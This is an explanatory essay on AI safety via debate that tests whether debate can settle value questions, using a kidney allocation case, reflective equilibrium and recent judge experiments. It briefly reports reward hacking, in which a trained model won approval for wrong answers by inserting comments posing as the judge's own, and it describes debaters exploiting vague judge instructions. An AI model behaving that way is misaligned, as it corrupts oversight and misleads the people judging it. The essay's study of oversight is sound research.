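# Can AI debate answer questions about values?

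## How AI debate works and why value questions are a special case

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more, or can do more, than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for answers to a question. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and names a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a limit of ordinary training. People can train a system by showing it what to do or, where the task is beyond them, by rating its attempts. Hardly anyone could steer a robot through a backflip, for example, but anyone can see whether the flip succeeded. Ratings stop helping once the output has flaws too subtle for the rater to notice. A second system could point out the flaws, but its objections may be just as hard to assess, and so may the replies to them.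 Debate lets the two systems continue this exchange until they reach a point the judge can decide.

Irving and colleagues wanted a way to teach AI systems what people want, so they considered questions about what to do from the start. One of their sample questions is whether to interview a job applicant named Eve, given her résumé. But most of the evidence since then comes from questions to which the experimenters already knew the answer.

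### The game

The simplest version has five parts.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and gives a verdict on who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each does best by making its own victory as likely as possible.

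The judge also needs an instruction, and Irving and colleagues suggest choosing the debater who "said the most useful true thing". The judge's verdicts serve as the training signal. Debaters improve by self-play, competing against copies of themselves as the strongest Go programs do. After training, a system can answer without a debate, because training has favoured answers that withstand objections. In this version, no debater has to defend a falsehood, and a debater can even win by arguing successfully that the question is too hard to decide.

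Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a debater who lies will tend to lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, and training will push both towards honesty. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical. It could hold for some judges and subjects but not others.

Their main reason for hope has to do with length. The full case for an answer is a tree of every relevant point, every reply to it and every reply to the reply, far too large for anyone to read. A debate follows a single path through the tree. If both debaters are strong and each picks its best line, the outcome of that path is evidence about the rest, much as one game between two Go masters is evidence about which opening move was better. An amateur who could never have found the moves can still count the score at the end.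 (A theorem about idealised judges gives this picture some mathematical support.)

The paper also reports one small experiment in which the judge, an image classifier, had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a lying one each named a digit in advance and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. Every image had a correct label, and the liar could select pixels misleadingly but could not falsify them.

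### The vacation example

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge would choose Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The judge had not thought of this and now favours Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater has no argument left that it expects to change the judge's mind, and resigns. It should not end as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge could have felt sure of Bali after Bob's opening answer and then of Alaska after Alice's objection.

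The time it takes to get a passport and the temperature in Bali are facts, but whether a warm holiday is better than a cold one is a matter of preference. The example works because Irving and colleagues assume that the judge can rank any two destinations once the debate has supplied the relevant facts.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a later paper that called for experiments with people in the debaters' roles, gives a variant of the holiday example in which the debaters mention the traveller's preference. One debater says Bali is way too hot, and the other replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. The first says Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and the second replies that it is January. The debaters treat the preference as another fact, which the traveller, who is also the judge, can confirm immediately. Neither debater argues that the traveller ought to want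 something else. If one argued that the flight to Bali is wrong because of its emissions, or that the traveller should spend the week with an ailing parent, facts about passports could not settle the argument. The judge would have to decide how much that consideration weighs, and the ranking that settled the original example would itself be in dispute.

### Factual, normative and mixed questions

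A factual question is about what is true, such as whether the passport can arrive within two weeks. A normative question is about what is good or right, or what someone should do, such as whether a person may break a promise to a friend to help a stranger who needs help more. Mixed questions need answers of both kinds. Whether a city should lower its speed limit depends on how many injuries the change would prevent, how much time drivers would lose, and how many lost hours are worth accepting to prevent one injury. The question about interviewing Eve is mixed too, as are most practical questions people bring to an adviser.

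Questions of fact and questions of value are easy to confuse. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that when people rate a system's statements as "better or worse", their ratings blend fact and value. Its examples of better statements include "rain is good for plants" and "many people dislike rain". The second statement is about people's values, but it is still a factual claim that a survey could check. Whether people are right to hold those values is a normative question.

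A debate about a question that mixes facts and values can make progress on the factual parts. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), which announced the method, describes two debaters whose full reasoning is too long to show, so they narrow their disagreement to simpler and simpler factual disputes until the judge can decide one directly. If two sides disagree about the speed limit mainly because they expect different numbers of injuries, resolving that factual dispute may be enough. But they may agree on the injuries and the lost hours and still disagree about the limit, in which case the remaining disagreement is not a factual dispute of this kind.

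### Why a normative question may have no checkable answer

Moral questions may have no true answers, though philosophers disagree about this. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Moral anti-realists deny this. Some think moral claims express attitudes such as approval, some think all moral claims are false, and others think their truth depends on human attitudes. If nothing makes one answer to a moral question true, the central claim of debate loses part of its meaning, because a debater cannot lie about what is right when there is no fact to misreport. It can still lie about the passport or the injuries.

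Even if moral realism is true and a value question has a correct answer, experimenters may have no agreed way to check it. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that moral principles cannot be derived from morally neutral facts, and that we have little choice but to justify them by some appeal to human judgement. On that view, any check on a judge's verdict is another judgement, and someone who rejected the verdict could reject the check too. The digit experiment avoided this problem because every image had a label.

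The answer may also differ between people or groups. Moral relativism, which many philosophers class as a form of anti-realism, holds that a moral claim is true or false only relative to the standards of some person or culture, so people in two societies can contradict each other and both be right. Answers can vary even if relativism is false, since the best vacation depends on who is taking it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of a trust game, in which an investor gives money to a trustee, who decides how much to return. The correct choice may be to return at least half in one community and something else in another. An experimenter could find the local answer by asking people there what a trustee should return, but would first have to choose whose answer counts.

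*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* takes no position on whether some actions are objectively and universally good, and notes that this kind of goodness can't yet be used as a training target anyway. It proposes a different target, defining the right answer as the one a person would give if they had access to all the world's knowledge, could think for as long as necessary, and had been shown their biases in a way that helped avoid them. The paper calls this condition reflective equilibrium.

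The phrase "reflective equilibrium" comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry, a person reaches equilibrium when they have revised their principles and judgements until the two agree. They start from considered judgements, those made when reasonably well informed, calm and with nothing to gain, and look for principles that would explain them. Someone might believe that promises always bind, and also that one should miss a lunch appointment to drive an injured stranger to hospital. They have to give up one of these beliefs or qualify the principle. In narrow reflective equilibrium, the initial judgements stay almost the same. In wide reflective equilibrium, a person weighs every plausible principle and all the relevant arguments, and may have to give up any judgement. The wide version is the relevant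 one for debate, because debaters are meant to raise arguments that the judge had not considered.

Reflective equilibrium gives "the right answer" a meaning that does not depend on moral realism, but it does not give experimenters known answers to check results against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the pure form of the wide version "an impossibly demanding method", so nobody has reached that state or can look up what it contains. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* says it is unclear whether the notion is even well defined for actual people, and that some disagreements between people and between cultures will probably survive it.

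### What the experiments have measured

Irving and colleagues recognized that success on factual questions might not carry over to moral ones. In their informal game, two people argue about whether a photograph, hidden from the judge, shows a cat or a dog. They granted that someone could believe debate works in this game and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They were worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. A judge who starts with a mistaken moral conviction may be unmoved by the better argument. They therefore listed a test of debate on moral questions with biased judges among the experiments still to be done. They suggested choosing a subject on which people answering alone tend to be biased, then checking whether the bias shrinks as the debate grows from one step to two or three. This test would not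 require a full set of right answers, though the experimenters would still have to agree on what counts as bias.

A few later studies used subjective questions, but most used questions with ground truth, an answer known independently of the debate, so that researchers could count the judge's mistakes. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. It also introduced consultancy, which became the usual comparison for debate. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, and the judge questions the expert before deciding. The experimenters pick the answer at random so that it is wrong half the time. Comparing debate with consultancy shows what an opponent adds. With human experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies,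 but Michael and colleagues found no difference when the language model GPT-4 replaced the experts. Consultancy is a fairly weak baseline, because the expert has to defend a false answer far more often than a good adviser would choose one. Some later studies use open consultancy, in which the expert argues for the answer it arrived at itself.

In studies from 2025 and 2026 on questions with known answers, debate helped human judges moderately and AI judges only under some conditions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, with about half of the judges starting from a false belief. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a clear gain, though the result is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Under consultancy, accuracy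 did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that human judges' accuracy on factual claims about COVID-19 rose 6.9 percentage points after debate and fell 1.3 after consultancy. Results with AI judges are more mixed. Carro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared debate with open consultancy on programming and logic problems and found that debate improved results for only three of five pairings of debater and judge. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just reporting them.

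These experiments use debate to inform a judge, but the original proposal was to train the debaters on the judge's verdicts. A recent test of such training is encouraging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. When the judge scored each solution without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, in part by inserting comments that posed as the judge's own. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher. The researchers had to cap the length of the criticisms, because otherwise the critic won almost every time by exploiting the judge's bias towards long answers. They chose mathematics because its answers can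 be checked, and they list value judgements among the tasks that most need a method of this kind. They also warn that when a task has no objective truth, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from merely persuasive argument.

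## What a judge could be asked to decide

The wording of the judge's instruction affects what the debaters learn to do. Irving and colleagues thought that the behaviour of strong debaters would depend critically on it, particularly on how much credit the judge gives for a better argument and how much for exposing a flaw. They also cited evidence that people can score higher on science tests when they are told to answer according to what is known rather than what they believe. Different wordings can lead to different verdicts on a question of value, but on a question of fact several wordings may lead to the same verdict, because a well-informed judge will usually prefer the true answer and find fewer flaws in the case for it.

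### One kidney, two patients

In an invented case, a hospital has one donor kidney and two compatible patients. The younger patient is 30, joined the waiting list a year ago and would probably gain 25 years of life from the transplant. The other is 60, has waited seven years, longer than anyone else on the list, and would probably gain 12 years. They are alike in every other relevant way. One debater argues for the younger patient and the other for the one who has waited longest. The judge is a member of the hospital's ethics committee.

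Real hospitals have less freedom than this. In the United States, a national network designs the allocation policies (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*). But researchers have put similar choices to members of the public, who disagree about them. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed 82 people three contested pairs in which one patient would gain more years of life and the other had waited longer. In one pair, 63% of responses favoured a patient who would gain 25 years and had waited five over one who would gain 20 and had waited seven. In another, 72% favoured a patient who would gain five years and had waited seven over one who would gain ten and had waited three. The third pair split almost evenly. The patients also differed in weight, dependents and ability to work,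 so these figures do not show how people would decide the simpler case.

After the debate about the kidney, the judge could receive any of seven instructions:

1. Decide which debater said the most true and useful thing.
2. Say which patient you would prefer to receive the kidney in light of these arguments.
3. Say which patient you would choose after much longer reflection.
4. Say which patient the ethics committee believes should receive the kidney, or would accept.
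5. Say which patient should receive it under the hospital's written policy.
6. Say whether either debater relied on a falsehood or a fallacy, or on a claim that conflicts with something you accepted earlier.
7. Say whether it is possible to decide between the patients at all.

### The most true and useful thing

Both debaters can tell the truth about the kidney. One points out that the younger patient would probably gain 13 more years of life than the older one, and the other that the older patient has waited six years longer. The judge can check the waiting times in the records and ask a specialist about the survival estimates, but neither check will show which statement is more useful.

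In the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), the host, Lucas Perry, remarked that the word "useful" brings in a lot of ethics and metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true. Irving agreed. He said that if the question is "What should we do?", the useful answer is the right action to take. A good debate would have to go into why actions are good, which involves ethics, metaethics and strategy. He estimated that it might draw on roughly all of human knowledge.

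On Irving's account, the verdict is right if the winning debater named the patient who ought to receive the kidney and gave true reasons. Asking the judge which statement was more useful keeps the whole of the original question but gives little help in answering it, because the judge must first form a view about which patient should receive the kidney. The 13 extra years are useful to someone who wants to save as many years of life as possible, and the six extra years of waiting are useful to someone who thinks waiting creates a claim to the kidney. A debater could exploit the word "useful" by adopting one of these standards without defending it. If the debater keeps the exchange on survival rates, the judge may start to read "useful" as "relevant to survival". The opponent can object, but the debaters will then be arguing about what makes an outcome good, which the judge cannot look up.

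The instruction also has the judge reward statements, while the hospital needs to decide which patient should get the kidney. In a 2018 talk, Askell, a philosopher who worked with Irving on debate, described the judge as choosing the "most true, valuable information". Suppose the debater for the younger patient reveals that the hospital's survival estimates are out of date. This could be the most valuable information in the debate even if the other patient has the better claim to the kidney. Irving said in the Future of Life Institute interview that training rewards the best arguments, although the aim is to get the best answers. He hoped the two would coincide, and said huge questions remained about whether the system works.

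Combining several considerations is a further difficulty. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary, so the debate narrows to a single point. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not work otherwise. Years of life can be added together, but there is no agreed rate for converting them into years of waiting. A debate that narrows to the waiting list can settle how long each patient has waited, but the judge must still decide how much the wait should count.

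### What the judge prefers, now or after reflection

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* contrasts the question "Do you prefer A or B?" with "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?", and suggests that answers to the first may be less accurate. A verdict on the second question is right if the judge correctly reports their own preference after hearing the arguments.

For some questions, asking for the judge's preference is nearly enough. Askell gives the example of two debaters advising someone on which bicycle to buy. One recommends a red road bike because it is easier to ride on the local hills. The buyer cares so much about the hills that saving $100 on the other bike makes no difference, so the opponent should concede, because nothing true they could say would change the result. But the buyer will ride the bike, whereas the ethics committee member will not receive the kidney. The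 committee member could report their preference accurately and still treat one of the patients unfairly, and under this instruction they are not asked to consider whether they are doing so.

A researcher can check a reported preference only indirectly, for example by presenting the same case again. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between pairs of hypothetical kidney patients in up to five sessions, and repeated six of the pairs. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same pair changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Boerstler and colleagues found changes of about 10% to 18% on contested pairs. Accidental choices probably explain few of these changes, because participants in the larger of Boerstler and colleagues' two experiments had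 to confirm every choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back to correct it less than 2% of the time. A judge could therefore choose different patients on different days and report their preference correctly each time.

This wording is also easy to exploit, because anything that changes the judge's preference counts as success. A vivid description of seven years on dialysis might change it even if it contains no reason the judge had overlooked. Some people change their views on these questions even when nobody is trying to persuade them. In the interviews by Keswani and colleagues, 4 of 20 participants did so while explaining their choices.

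Under the instruction about longer reflection, the judge's present preference may be a mistake. The verdict is right if it matches what the judge would conclude in reflective equilibrium. The judge cannot reach that state, so they can only predict that conclusion.

The hospital could test a modest version of the prediction by giving the judge a month and more information, then asking again. But a later answer is not always a more considered one. In the repeated-choice study by Keswani and colleagues, some participants changed their answers because they began taking fewer of the patients' features into account, and others seemed to change theirs at random. The researchers argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention. They also found that it is hard to tell from a record of people's choices why those choices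 changed.

Even a correct prediction may leave out something important, because a person could reflect for a long time and still reach a terrible conclusion. Irving said in the Future of Life Institute interview that he was not sure he would trust reflective equilibrium "applied incautiously", and that he would reject a conclusion that people should lock in their present values. The wording also makes false claims hard to refute. A debater could claim that everyone who thinks about kidney allocation for long enough comes to favour saving the most years of life. The opponent can point out that there is no evidence for this, but cannot produce the judge's future opinion to disprove it.

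### What a person or group believes

Someone could find out what the ethics committee believes by asking its members. The verdict is right if it matches their answer, whatever the judge thinks of the two patients.

Researchers can measure how well an AI system predicts such answers. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, trained four language models on 30 kidney choices from each of 132 people and tested them on each person's next ten. Training raised the best model's accuracy from 58% to 77%, or from 45% to 66% when people could also choose to flip a coin. The researchers could check predictions against people's actual choices, but there is no such ground truth for who ought to receive the kidney.

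The exact wording of the question matters here too. In the trust game from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, asking people how much most trustees return would not reveal how much a trustee should return. Similarly, committee members might believe that waiting time matters most, usually choose the patient with the better survival estimate, and be willing to accept either patient. A debater could cite whichever of these helps its side and treat it as the committee's view. "Would accept" is especially loose, because the debater can describe the conditions under which the committee would accept its answer. The debaters could also dispute which group counts (surgeons, patients on the list or the people who live nearby), and the view of a divided group depends on how one combines its members' answers.

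An AI judge could also get the group's view wrong if it predicts that view without asking anyone. Dickerson and colleagues compared people's choices with those of language models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models gave more weight to the years of life gained and the hours a patient could work after the transplant, while people gave more weight to waiting time and obesity. An AI judge with the same tendency could wrongly predict that the committee would favour the younger patient. Newer models may weigh these features differently, but the hospital would have to ask the committee to find out whether their predictions match its view.

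### What a rule requires

If the hospital's policy gives each kidney to the compatible patient who has waited longest, the judge can choose between two compatible patients by comparing the dates they joined the waiting list. The verdict is right if it follows from the policy, and the judge can check this by reading the policy and following the inference. The judge does not have to decide whether the policy is fair or whether this case deserves an exception.

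Few policies are that simple. Kidney allocation policies, as Keswani and colleagues describe them, generally aim to get the most benefit from transplants while reducing racial and socioeconomic disparities. When two such aims conflict, someone has to decide how much each counts before the policy can be applied. A single principle can cause the same difficulty. Askell's example is "do not harm someone needlessly". Pushing a person over while shaking their hand violates this principle, but pushing them to the ground to save them from a car does not. People apply the principle easily because they already have a sense of when harm is justified. A judge who applies it is making a moral judgement, even if asked only what follows from the principle.

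A debater can take advantage of this by choosing the most convenient of several rules or by disputing the meaning of a term. Under the waiting-time policy, for example, the debaters might argue whether the wait began when the patient joined the list or when dialysis started. If the policy does not define the term, the judge may have to consider what the rule is for, which could reopen the argument about fairness.

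### Juries and reasonable care

Courts have long asked ordinary people to apply standards of this kind after hearing arguments from two sides. In an American negligence trial, the jury decides what happened, such as how fast a driver was going. It also decides whether the driver took reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances. For example, the jury may have to decide whether a driver who kept to the speed limit was still going too fast for a wet road beside a school.

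Irving and colleagues consider legal argument a useful analogy for debate, because experts must explain technical matters to judges and juries who lack their training. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* mentions medical malpractice as a question that may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. In malpractice trials, expert witnesses usually tell the jury what competent doctors do, so part of the standard the jury applies becomes a factual question about the profession.

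Juries show that ordinary people can reach verdicts on a partly normative question and that a society can accept those verdicts. They provide much less evidence that the verdicts are correct. An appeal court can correct a trial judge who misstated the law, but it rarely replaces the jury's view of what was reasonable, and nobody has an independent answer to check that view against. The jury's task is also narrower than the ethics committee's. The court gives the jury its standard, so the jury does not have to decide whether the law of negligence is just. And reasonable care is a minimum, which several courses of action may satisfy. If the hospital had followed a fair procedure, a jury might find that it acted reasonably whichever patient received the kidney, but the committee still has to choose one patient.

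### Flaws in the arguments

The judge can look for falsehoods, fallacies and contradictions without deciding who should receive the kidney. Suppose the debater for the longest-waiting patient claims the patient will die within a month without a transplant. The opponent points to medical notes that describe the patient as stable on dialysis, and the judge reads them. If the claim was false, the judge is right to rule against the first debater. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes the hope that a capable judge could follow arguments they would never have thought of, by checking that the arguments are consistent with one another and with facts the judge can verify.

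Of the seven instructions, this one gives the judge the most to check. But a verdict about a flaw may do little to answer the original question, as Irving and colleagues recognized. They would let the judge punish a debater whom the opponent had exposed as misleading, even if that left the question unanswered. In the example, the debater for the longest-waiting patient loses because of a false prognosis, so the younger patient's side wins even though nobody has shown that seven years of waiting do not matter.

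Irving and colleagues want a debater to lose if one flaw is exposed, even if the debater also gave good arguments, so that a debate can follow a single line of argument. They worry that judges would find this rule unintuitive. A judge who heard one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point might still believe the first after learning that the second was misleading. The rule makes sense in a debate between perfect players, because a debater with a sound case would have no reason to include a bad argument. But real debaters make mistakes, and a moral conclusion may have several independent reasons behind it, so the judge could be right to accept the conclusion despite the bad argument.

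A debater could exploit the instruction by looking for harmless errors. It could also set up a contradiction by getting the judge to agree early on that a patient's age should never count, then claiming that choosing the younger patient would break that principle. That claim is debatable, since expected years of life and age are related but different. Even if the conflict is real, the judge could give up the principle instead of the choice, and consistency alone does not determine which one to give up.

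Pointing out a conflict can settle a practical question when the judge is already sure of the relevant value. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving described an experiment in which employers responded more often to résumés with white-sounding names than to otherwise identical résumés with Black-sounding names. A debater could tell a judge to ignore the name, and this would work if the judge already believed that the name should not matter. In the kidney case, the judge may have no equally strong belief favouring either patient.

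### Has the "ought" been answered or only moved?

A judge can more easily check what a group believes, what a written rule requires or whether an argument has a flaw than decide who ought to receive the kidney. Whether a verdict on one of these easier questions also settles who ought to receive the kidney depends on whether someone could accept the verdict as correct and still reasonably disagree about the patients.

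Suppose most of the committee believes that the younger patient should receive the kidney. A nurse who thinks that waiting gives a patient a claim to it could accept this and still think the committee is wrong. The committee's belief would settle the matter only for someone who thought its members had the right to decide or were likely to be correct. A living donor may be entitled to choose the recipient, and then the donor's wishes would come close to settling who should receive the kidney. But the donor's right to choose is itself a normative claim, and debaters arguing about what the donor wants take it for granted.

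A policy can answer the question for a doctor who has a duty to follow it, at least in ordinary cases, but not for the people writing the policy. They have to choose between a rule that favours years of life and one that favours waiting time, which is the original question applied to every future patient. Searching for flaws in the arguments may not give an answer either, because both debaters could argue without making a mistake. Even if one argument fails, there may be a better one for the same patient.

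These instructions therefore depend on an earlier value judgment about whom to ask, which rule to apply or which of the judge's beliefs to trust. Making that judgment first can still be worthwhile. A hospital could debate its policy in public before anyone knew which patients it would affect, then use AI debates only to apply it. The debaters would have less room to change the standard to suit one patient. But the hospital would have to describe each verdict as an application of its policy, because calling it a finding about who deserved the kidney would hide the most important decision, the choice of policy.

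### Whether it is possible to decide

Under the last instruction, the judge says whether anyone can decide the question yet. A debater can win by convincing the judge that nobody can, and the reasons can be very different. Irving and colleagues mention that the debaters might not know the answer or that the debate might take too long. They also suggest that a debater in the vacation example could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare.

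In the kidney case, the survival estimates might be missing, or the committee might know every relevant fact and still be unable to weigh 13 years of life against six years of waiting. More medical information would help only with the first problem. In interviews by Keswani and colleagues, 6 of 20 people expressed uncertainty about their decisions, and some said that more information about the patients might change their minds. The judge can check a claim that information is missing by asking which fact the committee needs and how it would affect the choice. A claim that the two considerations are incomparable is much harder to check. A debater might exploit this difference by showing that a survival estimate is unreliable and encouraging the judge to conclude that the question has no answer.

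AI judges may be poor at recognizing when people would find a choice too close to call. When Dickerson and colleagues let language models flip a coin to decide which of two patients should get a kidney, the models chose the coin flip much less often than people did. Rewording the option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. After training on human choices, the models flipped the coin more often, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin.

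Irving hoped that debaters would decline to answer questions on which people disagree too much. He told the Future of Life Institute that this depends on the strong assumption that people can safely delay certain ethical decisions. As an example of when they can't, he gave a car with no brakes heading for an obstacle. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* makes a similar assumption when it describes inaction as a fallback that is usually safe for long-term questions.

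The kidney case is more like the car, because a donor kidney lasts only a day or two outside the body. If the committee did nothing, neither patient would receive it, which neither debater had defended. If the judge ruled that the question could not be decided, the hospital would still need a way to choose, and that raises the issue of fairness again. Flipping a coin would give the patients equal chances, while relying on the waiting list would give the kidney to the older patient, as if that patient's debater had won.

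## The view that debate extends a person's own reflection

If the committee member could think about the two kidney patients for a hundred years, with every relevant fact and argument available, they might choose a different patient than they would today. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell treat the choice made after all that thinking as the right answer. Since nobody can think for that long, they propose using debate to estimate where the thinking would lead. They drew on the work of Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original debate paper, who had already proposed a related way for AI systems to extend human reasoning. On this view, the judge uses their own values to weigh the debaters' arguments, so they can learn something about their own considered opinion from the verdict.

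### A definition and a procedure

Irving told the Future of Life Institute that the right answer can be defined as the one a person would reach after thinking for a very long time, but that this definition is strange because nobody can carry it out. He wanted a definition that splits the thinking into pieces people can handle. Someone who reflected for long enough would work through every argument and reply, while two strong debaters follow the path most likely to overturn the answer. Irving therefore presents debate as both a definition of what it means to simulate long reflection and an algorithm for training AI systems.

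The theorem about idealised judges shows how much thinking a short exchange could replace. Irving and colleagues model the judge as a computer program, H, that can check only fairly simple claims. Without debaters, H can answer only the questions it can work out for itself. If one debater, Alice, may offer evidence, H can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. If her opponent, Bob, may reply, H can settle whether there is a statement x Alice can make that survives every possible reply y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow at a moderate (polynomial) rate with the length of the question, perfect debaters allow H to settle any problem in the class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

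One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million and how many of them are in the lower half. If her total is wrong, she must also be wrong about one of the halves, and Bob says which. They repeat this with that half, and after about twenty divisions they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Someone counting alone might have to test every number.

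In the theorem, the judge is a program chosen to suit the problem, so its verdict on the last step is correct by design. That works for a question with a correct answer, such as whether a number is prime. But a debate about the kidney could narrow to whether six more years of waiting outweigh 13 more years of life, and the theorem gives no reason to trust anyone's answer to that. The theorem supports the claim that debate can compress a long process of reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the judge's values are a good starting point.

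The theorem also assumes that the debaters play perfectly. In the ideal game, a debater who switches to a new argument loses. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule would be unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they justify it by supposing that trained debaters already use the best arguments available. Irving acknowledged in the interview that real debaters may fall short of this. If one debater claims there are no black swans when exactly one exists, the opponent has to find it. A moral question might likewise depend on a single consideration that neither debater thinks of. The judge would then accept a conclusion that longer reflection would have overturned.

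### Rawls, Yudkowsky and Christiano

The idea of testing a moral view against all the arguments comes from Rawls. He introduced the term "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), although he had recommended essentially the same method earlier without naming it (Cath 2016, in the *Oxford Handbook of Philosophical Methodology*). Rawls was concerned that people's ordinary moral judgements contain "irregularities and distortions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and he meant the method to correct them. In debate, the debaters take over the search for arguments, but the person still has to respond to them.

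People use Rawls's term "reflective equilibrium" in two ways. *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* (2013), a comment on an online forum, notes that philosophers often mean a temporary agreement among a person's present judgements, which new arguments may disturb. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, and others on the forum meant a final, stable state that a person would reach after considering all possible moral arguments. Irving and Askell also mean the final state, so a judge who feels settled at the end of a debate may not have reached it.

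In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what an AI system far more capable than people should try to do. He gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and decides to take box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition, or what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B. Yudkowsky proposed that the system should act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It should act where those wishes agree and leave options open where they diverge. He wrote that he might abandon the proposal the following year.

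Fred's volition can also differ from what he says he values. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes can never justify killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. His system could discover the hatred by examining Fred's mind, but a debater could only accuse Fred of it, and Fred, as the judge, could deny it.

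Debate is also more limited than Yudkowsky's proposal in another way. He measured the "distance" between people and their volition by how hard it would be to explain the volition to them. At a short distance, they would readily agree once it was explained. At a medium distance, they would need a long education first, and at a long distance, they would find their own volition incomprehensible. A debate can go only as far as the judge can follow, which rules out the longest distances. This limit also protects the judge. Yudkowsky thought that people helping one another should stay within a short distance, and that if the person being helped has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Debate applies much the same rule to AI systems, because they have to convince the judge.

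Christiano's method, iterated amplification, breaks up the question instead of modelling the person. As Irving and colleagues describe it, a person who cannot answer a question divides it into simpler ones, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. Researchers then train the system on the combined answers so that it can help with harder questions. A person deciding about the kidney might ask how many years each patient would gain, whether waiting creates a claim to treatment, and whether the hospital has promised anything to people on the list.

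Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification. The two are closely related in theory, since computer scientists can define the complexity class PSPACE either by games of limited length or by repeated subdivision to a limited depth. In amplification, though, the person has to think of every relevant question. Employers who never ask whether an applicant's name has influenced them could carry that bias into each part of the answer, whereas in debate an opponent can raise the question.

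### Why arguments might improve a moral judgement

The view assumes that people can explain good reasons to one another. Irving said he did not expect any "magic in decision making". He would expect a very intelligent person with a better way of answering a question to be able to explain it, and he would not want to take the answer on faith. He recognised that the reasons they gave might be rationalisations, but he hoped that a judge who heard all the relevant arguments would still decide better than one who heard none.

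But some good judgement may be hard to put into words. Irving said that debate as he had described it could not use statistical intuition, such as the feeling that it will rain tomorrow that a forecaster gets after seeing years of weather records. An experienced nurse might sense in the same way that a decision is unfair to a patient. Irving and colleagues suggest that people may not want to rely on answers nobody can explain, even if the systems giving them are more capable. That is a sensible precaution, but it means debate mainly extends the part of reflection that people can express. The judge can still respond to an argument intuitively, without stating the principle behind the response.

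Another premise is that many disagreements about values depend on facts or consequences that someone has missed. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* says that human values are entangled with many facts and that researchers cannot cleanly separate them. In a variant of the kidney case, a committee member might favour the patient who has waited longest because they assume the younger one can wait for the next kidney. Learning that the younger patient is unlikely to match another donor could change the member's mind without changing their values. Debate suits this kind of disagreement. In the original case, the committee already knows the relevant facts, so the premise gives less reason to expect debate to make progress.

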